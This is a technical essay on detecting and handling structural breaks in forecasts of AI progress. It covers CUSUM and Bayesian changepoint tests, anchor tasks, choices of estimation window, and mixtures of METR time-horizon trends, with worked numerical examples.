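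A worse problem is that the worked example treats the old trend as known. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the earlier rate ran from 6 to 11 points a year. If the true rate was 11 all along and the forecaster used 8, the errors would grow by half a point with each release. The CUSUM total would pass 4 at the tenth release, signaling a break after 20 months even though nothing had changed. An alarm therefore shows that the forecaster's line is wrong, but not whether the trend changed or the line was wrong from the start.

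The best allowance for a jump is half the size of the shift, as Bourazas explains, but a change of slope has no fixed size because the error keeps growing. Published tables mostly cover jumps. Knoth's free software package, *Statistical Process Control* (2024), also calculates run lengths under drift, which is closer to what a change of slope produces.

### Putting a probability on a break

An alarm is either on or off, whereas a forecaster would usually rather have a probability. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, compute one after every observation. Their method keeps track of the run length, the time since the last break, and gives a probability to every possible value of it. After each new observation there are two possibilities:

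weight that the run continues = old weight × fit × (1 − H)

weight that a new run starts = sum over all runs of (old weight × fit × H)

The fit is how probable the new observation was, given the data in that run. The hazard, H, is the chance of a break at any given step. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights converts it to a probability.

Suppose a forecaster expects a break about every five years, or once in 30 releases, so H is 1/30. For simplicity, assume that before a release either the old trend still holds (29/30) or a break has just happened (1/30), and that a break triples the standard deviation of the next score. The new model then scores three standard deviations above the old trend line. The density of that result is 0.0044 under the old trend and 0.081 after a break. Multiplying each density by its starting probability and dividing by the sum of the two products raises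 the probability of a break from 3% to 39%. An error of two standard deviations would have raised it only to 6%.

The method also forecasts the next observation by averaging over all the run lengths. This forecast becomes less certain when a break looks likely, because a new run has little data.

The method's weak point for AI is that the result depends on H. If the forecaster had expected a break every ten years, the same result would have given a 24% chance instead of 39%. In a long series, the data soon outweigh this choice. Adams and MacKay tested the method on long series, including 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well and 111 years of weekly records of coal-mining disasters. With a few dozen AI models, much of the answer depends on what the forecaster believed at the start. Adams and MacKay's examples also had no trend within a run, so someone monitoring AI progress would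 have to fit a line in each run, which requires even more data.

### Why AI data strain these tests

Breaks are also hard to detect because many analyses keep only the models that set a record, which makes the errors lopsided. If progress slows, new models stop beating the record and drop out of the data, so a CUSUM that uses only records has nothing to add up. One remedy, which Epoch AI used, is to carry the best score forward to every day until a new model beats it. This makes a stall visible, but it turns a handful of models into hundreds of daily values, nearly all of them copies. A test that treated these values as independent would find many false breaks.

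Records also rise when companies release more models. With noise of 3 points, the best of five equally capable models will score about 3.5 points above their true level on average, and the best of 20 about 5.6. Releasing 20 models instead of five would therefore raise the record by about 2 points without any progress. Epoch AI guarded against this partly by repeating its analysis on the main numbered releases of three companies, whether or not they set records.

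Shared benchmarks create another kind of dependence. If two indices include the same mathematics test and that test leaks into training data, the trends in both will change at the same time. Because these changes have the same cause, they don't count as two independent confirmations.

Tests with a ceiling can hide a speed-up or produce a false slowdown. For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI corrected each raw score for guessing and for the highest score attainable:

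corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

On a four-option test where 5% of the questions are faulty, the guessing rate is 25% and the maximum score might be 95%. A model that improves from 90% to 93% has then gone from 92.9% to 97.1% of the way from the guessing rate to the maximum, which multiplies its odds of success by 2.6. Without correcting for guessing and faulty questions, the odds rise only 1.5-fold. A forecaster who got the maximum wrong could mistake steady progress for a slowdown, especially since the newest models tend to score in this range.

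Even when a break is real, its estimated date may be unstable. One online analysis refitted METR's time horizons thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. Half of the fitted dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The author leaned towards chain-of-thought reasoning as the cause, although o1-preview came out months after most of the fitted dates. Commenters suggested reinforcement learning or cleaner data. There were so many plausible causes in the same year that people could have explained almost any date.

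### Record 12 of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small example of what a break test can and can't establish. Since May 2024, people in this public contest have competed to train a copy of GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. By May 2025, 21 successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3. METR (2026) finds such contests useful for measuring AI's contribution to research because they let researchers compare what agents add with what people achieved before. Because the target loss is fixed, new test questions can't explain a break.

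An online commenter ran a sup-F test on the records, plotting training time against record number on logarithmic scales. The strongest break came at record 12, which introduced FlexAttention, a faster way of computing the step in which a model relates words to one another. The slope changed from −0.80 to −0.53, which means that each doubling of the number of records cut training time by 43% before the break and by 31% after it. The summary, written by Google's Gemini, attributes the change to the easy improvements running out.

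That explanation is plausible, but record number is an odd measure of effort. If contestants began submitting smaller improvements more often, the gain per record would fall even if training time kept dropping just as fast each month. The commenter notes that progress by calendar date was very uneven. The summary also gives no F value, so readers cannot compare the result with the 11.72 threshold.

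A deeper objection is that every record builds on the one before. One lucky discovery lowers the training time of all later records, so the errors accumulate instead of fading. Casini and Perron list errors of this kind among those that the standard theory rules out, and a series of accumulated luck often looks as if its slope had changed. It would be safer to test the individual improvements. If training time follows a power law in the record number n, then

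n × ln(previous time / new time)

should stay close to 0.80 before the break and 0.53 after it, and luck in one record no longer carries over into all the rest. The individual values would be noisy, and with 11 of them before the break, a fall from 0.80 to 0.53 might well not be significant.

### Checks that need no long series

A forecaster can sometimes find a break by comparing two models that match on the input but differ on the outcome. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores are 15.5 points apart. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the scores of two equally capable models has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The observed gap is 3.7 times that, so this one pair is stronger evidence of a break than the six releases in the CUSUM example.

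This check could have worked as soon as o1 was tested in late 2024, but only for people who knew the losses. OpenAI published them almost two years later, a longer delay than any in the table above.

The two models in the pair have to be equal on the input. In the toy example from the first section, ten times the training compute brought 10 points, so a threefold error in one model's compute estimate would create a false gap of 4.8 points. Estimates for closed models can easily be that far off. The forecaster should also choose the pair in advance, because the 149 models in Epoch AI's first analysis form 11,026 pairs, and some will be far apart by luck.

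Anchor tasks help to tell a real change from a change in how models are tested. The evaluator keeps these tasks, with the same wording and scoring, in every version of a test. Suppose an old model scored 60% on the first version and scores 68% on the second. If it still scores 60% on the anchors, the new tasks are easier. If its anchor score has also risen to 68%, the cause is probably the testing software, the prompts or the compute budget, because the model and the anchor tasks are the same. Retesting a few old models takes days, and the evaluator can do it before publishing any results from the new version.

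Thirty anchors are enough for a rough check. Fithian found 83% consistency between attempts, and at that rate about five of the 30 would have mixed results. If each of those is like a coin toss, a retest will typically move the score by one or two tasks, or about 5 percentage points. A change of 8 points could therefore be luck with 30 anchors, but would be hard to explain as luck with 100.

Anchors become less useful over time, however. Developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and new models will then do better on the anchors than on fresh tasks of the same difficulty. An evaluator can check for this by adding a few fresh tasks to each version of the test and comparing results. An anchor also stops linking old and new models once all the old models fail it or all the new ones pass it, so a test that covers several years needs overlapping sets of anchors.

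Another check is to compare two conversions that should agree. A forecaster might predict a model's time horizon once from its ECI score and once from its release date, then track the difference. Anything that affects both predictions equally cancels out, which makes the difference less noisy than either prediction:

variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors and ρ is the correlation between them. If both errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and their correlation is 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If only one of the conversions had changed, applying the CUSUM from the earlier example to this difference would detect the change at the fourth release instead of the sixth.

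When both series change together, the difference between them doesn't reveal the change. The ECI and METR's horizons both sped up in 2024, so comparing them would have given little warning. For such cases, Casini and Perron instead recommend testing several series jointly for a common break date. This can estimate the date much more precisely, but only to the extent that the series have separate sources of error.

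A disagreement also can't show which conversion has failed, as when WeirdML showed no acceleration but Epoch AI's other three measures did. A third conversion can sometimes help identify which one failed. In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster while the ECI and METR's own capability index stayed on their earlier trends, which suggests that the link between loss and capability had changed. But if the two indices rely on many of the same models and similar tests, they provide less evidence than two independent indices would.

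## How can a forecast be protected against a conversion that no longer holds?

A forecaster who finds that a conversion has broken usually has only a few data points from after the break to work with. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because recessions and policy changes keep breaking their models. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, describe several ways to recover quickly after a break. They also warn that no known method protects against a break that comes after the forecast is made. A forecaster can only allow for such breaks in the range of outcomes.

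### Why shifts in level do the most damage

A model can be wrong in many ways and still forecast about as well as it fitted the past. If it leaves out a variable whose average stays the same, the resulting errors tend to cancel out over time. But a lasting shift in the average level of a series biases every later forecast in the same direction. Econometricians now regard such shifts as the main cause of systematic forecast failure.

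Most standard models make this worse because their forecasts return to a fixed, built-in long-run path. Castle and Hendry plotted successive two-year forecasts of American GDP around the 2008 recession. The forecasts kept heading back towards the old path while GDP fell, so the chart looked like a hedgehog's spines.

A change in the slope of a capability index appears as a shift in level if the forecaster looks at the index's growth rate instead of its score. For example, the growth rate might rise from 8 points a year to 15.5.

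The simplest remedy, intercept correction, is to add the latest error to the next forecast. If the old trend predicted a score of 150 and the model scored 156, the forecaster raises the next prediction by 6 points. A more drastic remedy is to drop the old trend and forecast from recent changes, for example by adding last year's gain to the latest score.

Both remedies adapt quickly, but they also carry the latest noise into the forecast. Suppose scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ, and the level has jumped by d points. The average squared error of the next forecast is then

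without correction: d² + σ²

with correction: 2σ²

so the correction helps only if the jump is larger than σ. Clements and Hendry (1996) found the same trade-off in more realistic models, where a correction may reduce bias only by increasing the variance of the errors.

The table shows the remedies applied to a score whose slope changes from 8 to 15.5 points a year, with noise of 3 points. The forecaster knows the old line exactly and, a year after the change, predicts the score one year ahead.

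| Method | Typical error if the slope changed | Typical error if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Old line | 15.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Old line plus the latest error | 8.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Latest score plus last year's gain | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |

Using last year's gain halves the error if the slope changed, but more than doubles it if the slope stayed the same. Averaging gains over a longer period would reduce the noise, but the forecast would adjust more slowly to a real change.

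A method of this kind can forecast well without describing the world correctly. In Castle and Hendry's example, such a method predicted British GDP from 2008 to 2012 with much less bias than a conventional model, though they knew it was misspecified and advise against using it for policy. Last year's gain might predict the next AI model's score better than a careful model of compute and algorithms, but it wouldn't help estimate the effect of a cap on training compute.

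Forecasts of growth can also look more accurate than they are. In an artificial example from Castle and Hendry, nearly every growth rate fell inside its 95% interval, but the forecasts were slightly too low on average, so the implied level drifted steadily away from the true one. An error of 3% a month is hard to notice at first, but it compounds to 43% in a year.

### How much old data to keep

After a break, the obvious step is to discard everything from before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. Old data bias the estimate, but they also reduce its noise, which matters a lot when there are few new observations. For a simple average of n₁ old and n₂ new observations, the expected squared error is

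(d · n₁ / n)² + σ² / n, where n = n₁ + n₂

and d is again the size of the break.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how far the acceptance rate for AI-written code falls below test scores. The gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 6 points. Twelve models came out before the average gap changed, and four have come out since.

| Data used | Typical error if the gap changed by 3 points | Typical error if it changed by 12 points |
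|---|---|---|
| 4 new models | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 4 new and 4 old models | 2.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 4 new and 12 old models | 2.7 points | 9.1 points |

Keeping old data makes the forecast slightly better after the small break and much worse after the large one. Pesaran and Timmermann prove a similar result for regressions. A forecaster should keep more old data if the break is small, if there are few new observations, or if the data have become noisier since the break.

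In practice, nobody knows the date or size of a break exactly. In simulations of this situation with 100 to 200 observations, estimating the date and discarding the earlier data worked well after a large break. After a small break, it was better to skip estimating the date, fit the model to data starting from many different dates, and average the forecasts. Using the estimated break to calculate the ideal amount of old data to keep generally did slightly worse than discarding all of it, because the estimates were too inaccurate.

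AI forecasters have far fewer observations. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three times as many observations as unknown parameters, so even a straight line, which has two parameters, needs data from four to six models. With a frontier release every two months, collecting that data takes eight months to a year.

METR's revised time horizons show how much a forecast depends on the starting year of the data. The doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, a 10-hour horizon would grow to 36, 69 or 174 hours in a year. The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, which suggests a break in the trend too large to fix by averaging over starting years.

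Old data may also become useful again if a series with several breaks returns to its earlier behaviour, as Pesaran and Timmermann note. For example, if gains from reinforcement learning ran out and horizons went back to doubling every seven months, models from before 2024 would be a better guide than those from 2025.

### Two trends in one forecast

A forecaster who can't tell which trend will continue can include both. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 10 hours. With METR's original doubling time of seven months and the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, the horizon after 12 months would be

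10 · 2^(12/7) ≈ 33 hours

10 · 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 101 hours

Averaging the two trends gives a forecast that matches neither. Averaging the doubling times gives 48 hours, averaging the number of doublings gives about 58 hours, and averaging the two horizons gives 67 hours.

A mixture instead gives each trend a probability. Suppose each trend has a probability of 50%, and outcomes scatter around it with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. The table compares this mixture with a single trend that passes through 58 hours and has the same scatter.

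| Horizon after 12 months | Single averaged trend | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 hours | 24% | 41% |
| 45 to 75 hours | 54% | 18% |
| Above 75 hours | 22% | 41% |

The averaged trend puts most of the probability on values that neither trend predicts. It also gives only a 6% chance of more than 100 hours, compared with 25% for the mixture, which matters to anyone preparing for very capable agents. Widening the averaged forecast to match the mixture's overall spread would raise that chance to 20% but leave the forecast centred on 58 hours.

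The mixture suits a forecaster who is unsure which of two distinct explanations is right, for example that gains from reinforcement learning are about to run out or that they will continue. If every doubling time between 3.6 and seven months seems equally plausible, the forecaster should spread the weight over several trends, which makes the middle of the range more likely.

Each new measurement changes each trend's weight in proportion to how probable that trend made the measurement, as in Adams and MacKay's method. The table shows the weight on the fast trend, starting from 50%, after one measurement that falls exactly on that trend. The larger noise value, 0.93 doublings, matches the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

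| Months later | Slow trend | Fast trend | Weight on fast trend, noise of 0.5 doublings | Weight on fast trend, noise of 0.93 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 hours | 18 hours | 58% | 52% |
| 6 | 18 hours | 32 hours | 79% | 59% |
| 9 | 24 hours | 57 hours | 95% | 70% |
| 12 | 33 hours | 101 hours | 99% | 82% |

One measurement after three months should therefore change a forecaster's view very little. The figures in the last column are probably too cautious, because METR's intervals allow for a new set of tasks. Models tested on the same tasks share some of the error, and that shared error cancels out when a forecaster compares them.

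The weights only compare the trends in the mixture with each other, so they can't show that both are wrong. If progress stalled and the horizon after a year were only 11 hours, the slow trend would end up with nearly all the weight, even though the result would be more than three standard deviations below its prediction. A forecaster can guard against this by giving 10% of the starting weight to a third, very broad possibility, such as one centred on 58 hours with a standard deviation of two doublings. The stall would raise its weight to about 80%. This third possibility also gives some probability to a break that has not happened yet.

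### How quickly do forecasters update?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record). In April and May 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, it asked what the longest would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

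The panel's medians imply growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and the end of the year. That is a doubling every 216 days, almost exactly METR's original seven months. This trend had been out of date for some time. Three months before the survey, METR had published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would have led to 5.8 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the medians with more than seven months left in the year.

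The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. Their median date for a horizon of eight hours at 80% success was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so reaching it in 2030 implies that each doubling takes more than two years. The medians come from separate questions and don't have to agree, and some panellists may have expected a sharp slowdown. Still, anyone who had calculated the implied doubling time would probably have reconsidered one of their answers.

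The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. This slow change is reasonable, because nine months of news should not change a forecast for 2040 very much. More surprisingly, 11% moved down by more than one level, while 15% moved up by more than one. Some of these larger changes may be noise rather than responses to evidence.

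Shorter forecasts have a mixed record. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. The 421 people who answered a survey about 2025, most of them with some experience in AI, did fairly well on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and much too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

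Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, which they expected to be $16 billion but was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024, the total for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. The 3.4-fold growth they expected would have brought that to about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth.

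A forecaster can be slow to update because they keep using an old growth rate or because they start from an old number. The second problem is much easier to fix.

### Writing down what a conversion assumes

An AI forecaster can get most of the available protection by keeping a short written record for each conversion. The record for the 10-hour example might look like this.

| Entry | What the forecaster writes |
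|---|---|
| Assumed constant | The mix of tasks, the limit on inference compute, and how difficulty rises with human working time |
| Would retire the slow trend | A horizon above 65 hours after 12 months |
| Would retire the fast trend | A horizon below 51 hours after 12 months |
| Date for re-estimation | In six months, or sooner if METR changes its tasks |
| Second route | A horizon converted from the ECI score |
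| Question about the outcome | What share of the 4–8-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate will agents finish unaided? |
| Version | Name of the task suite and date of the reading |

The list of assumptions can reveal a break before any statistical test does. If a forecaster had written in 2023 that models answer almost immediately, o1-preview would have contradicted that assumption the day it was released. The list should cover everything a developer or evaluator could change, including training methods, inference budgets and the choice of tasks.

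The observation that would retire a conversion has to be one that could realistically occur. The thresholds in the table are the edges of each trend's 95% range, assuming noise of half a doubling. If the fast trend is right, there is about a 90% chance that the horizon will be above 65 hours after a year, which would retire the slow trend. The two ranges overlap between 51 and 65 hours at that point, so a measurement there would retire neither trend. After six months, the horizon would have to be above 36 hours to retire the slow trend, and the chance of that is only 37% even if the fast trend is right, so a forecaster who checked then would probably get an inconclusive result.

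ryan_greenblatt came close to this practice when he revised his timelines because GPT-5 had fallen well short of an eight-hour horizon.

Setting a date for re-estimation keeps the forecaster from refitting the trend after every exciting or disappointing release. But a forecast could stay broken for months before that date, so the forecaster should also review it as soon as an observation shows that the conversion no longer holds.

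Forecasting the same outcome with two methods is useful only if they rely on different evidence. Converting the ECI into a time horizon and extrapolating METR's horizons both depend mainly on benchmark results for coding and mathematics. Naam found much larger disagreements when he compared benchmark horizons with work inside companies. Until someone explains such a disagreement, forecasters should widen the range of their forecast rather than just average the two results, which would hide the disagreement.

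Asking about the outcome directly avoids some conversions. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups may have disagreed mainly about how benchmark progress would translate into the wider outcome, so the benchmark scores could not show who was right. Epoch AI therefore recommends collecting more data on real-world effects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes questions on revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up researchers, as well as benchmark scores. The group found it useful to register its forecasts for 2025 in advance and did so again for 2026.

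Outcome questions still need a rule for what happens if the measure changes. The survey about 2025 included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but in April OpenAI removed the category, so nobody could score the answers. Question writers can name a substitute measure in advance, or state that the question is void if the measure changes.

Recording the version matters even for a familiar index, because a revision can change a forecast without any new model. METR's January revision raised Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon from 289 minutes to 320 and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Together, these changes raise a one-year projection from 22 hours to 37. METR keeps a dated log of changes on its results page, so a forecaster can check whether a surprise came from a new release, a correction or a new warning about the tests.

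### What the precautions cost

Forecasters who update quickly can overreact. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. The fast trend implied 8.1 hours by then, and the slow trend 6.4. Given the noise in METR's measurement, a forecaster who had put 50% on the fast trend should have moved to about 57%. Cotra updated much further, raising her guess to more than 100 hours by December, although she also had results on individual long tasks.

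Outcomes often arrive too late to guide a decision. A government planning job retraining in 2027 can't wait for employment figures from 2030. Even benchmark results can be slow. METR says one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't publish a time horizon for every model. A reasonable compromise is to forecast an early part of the outcome, such as the share of delegated tasks that agents finish or the share of AI-written code that maintainers accept. Forecasters can check these measures within months. They still have to convert them to employment, but in fewer steps than a benchmark score requires.

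Responding to a break with a more complicated model can make the forecast worse. After 2024, a forecaster could add terms for inference compute, reinforcement learning, data quality and the number of releases, and the model would almost certainly fit the past better. But each extra coefficient adds noise. Castle and Hendry also warn that if an irrelevant variable fits well by chance and later shifts, the forecast shifts with it although the outcome has not changed. They report that a selected model with fewer terms can predict better than the true model when some of the true coefficients are small and hard to estimate.

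Combining a few simple methods is usually safer than relying on one. In simulations that Castle and Hendry describe, the average of three forecasts often came close to the smallest error available one step ahead. The forecasts came from an econometric model, a quickly adapting method, and a rule that predicts each value from the previous one. Pesaran and Timmermann note that equal weights are hard to beat because estimating the weights adds error. That is a good reason to start a mixture with 50% on each trend and change the weights only in response to new measurements.

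Averaging too many methods also makes a forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could be due to chance, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Castle and Hendry likewise advise removing very bad methods before averaging. The forecaster has to choose which methods to keep before seeing the answers, because a team picked afterwards will look more accurate than it could have been in real time.
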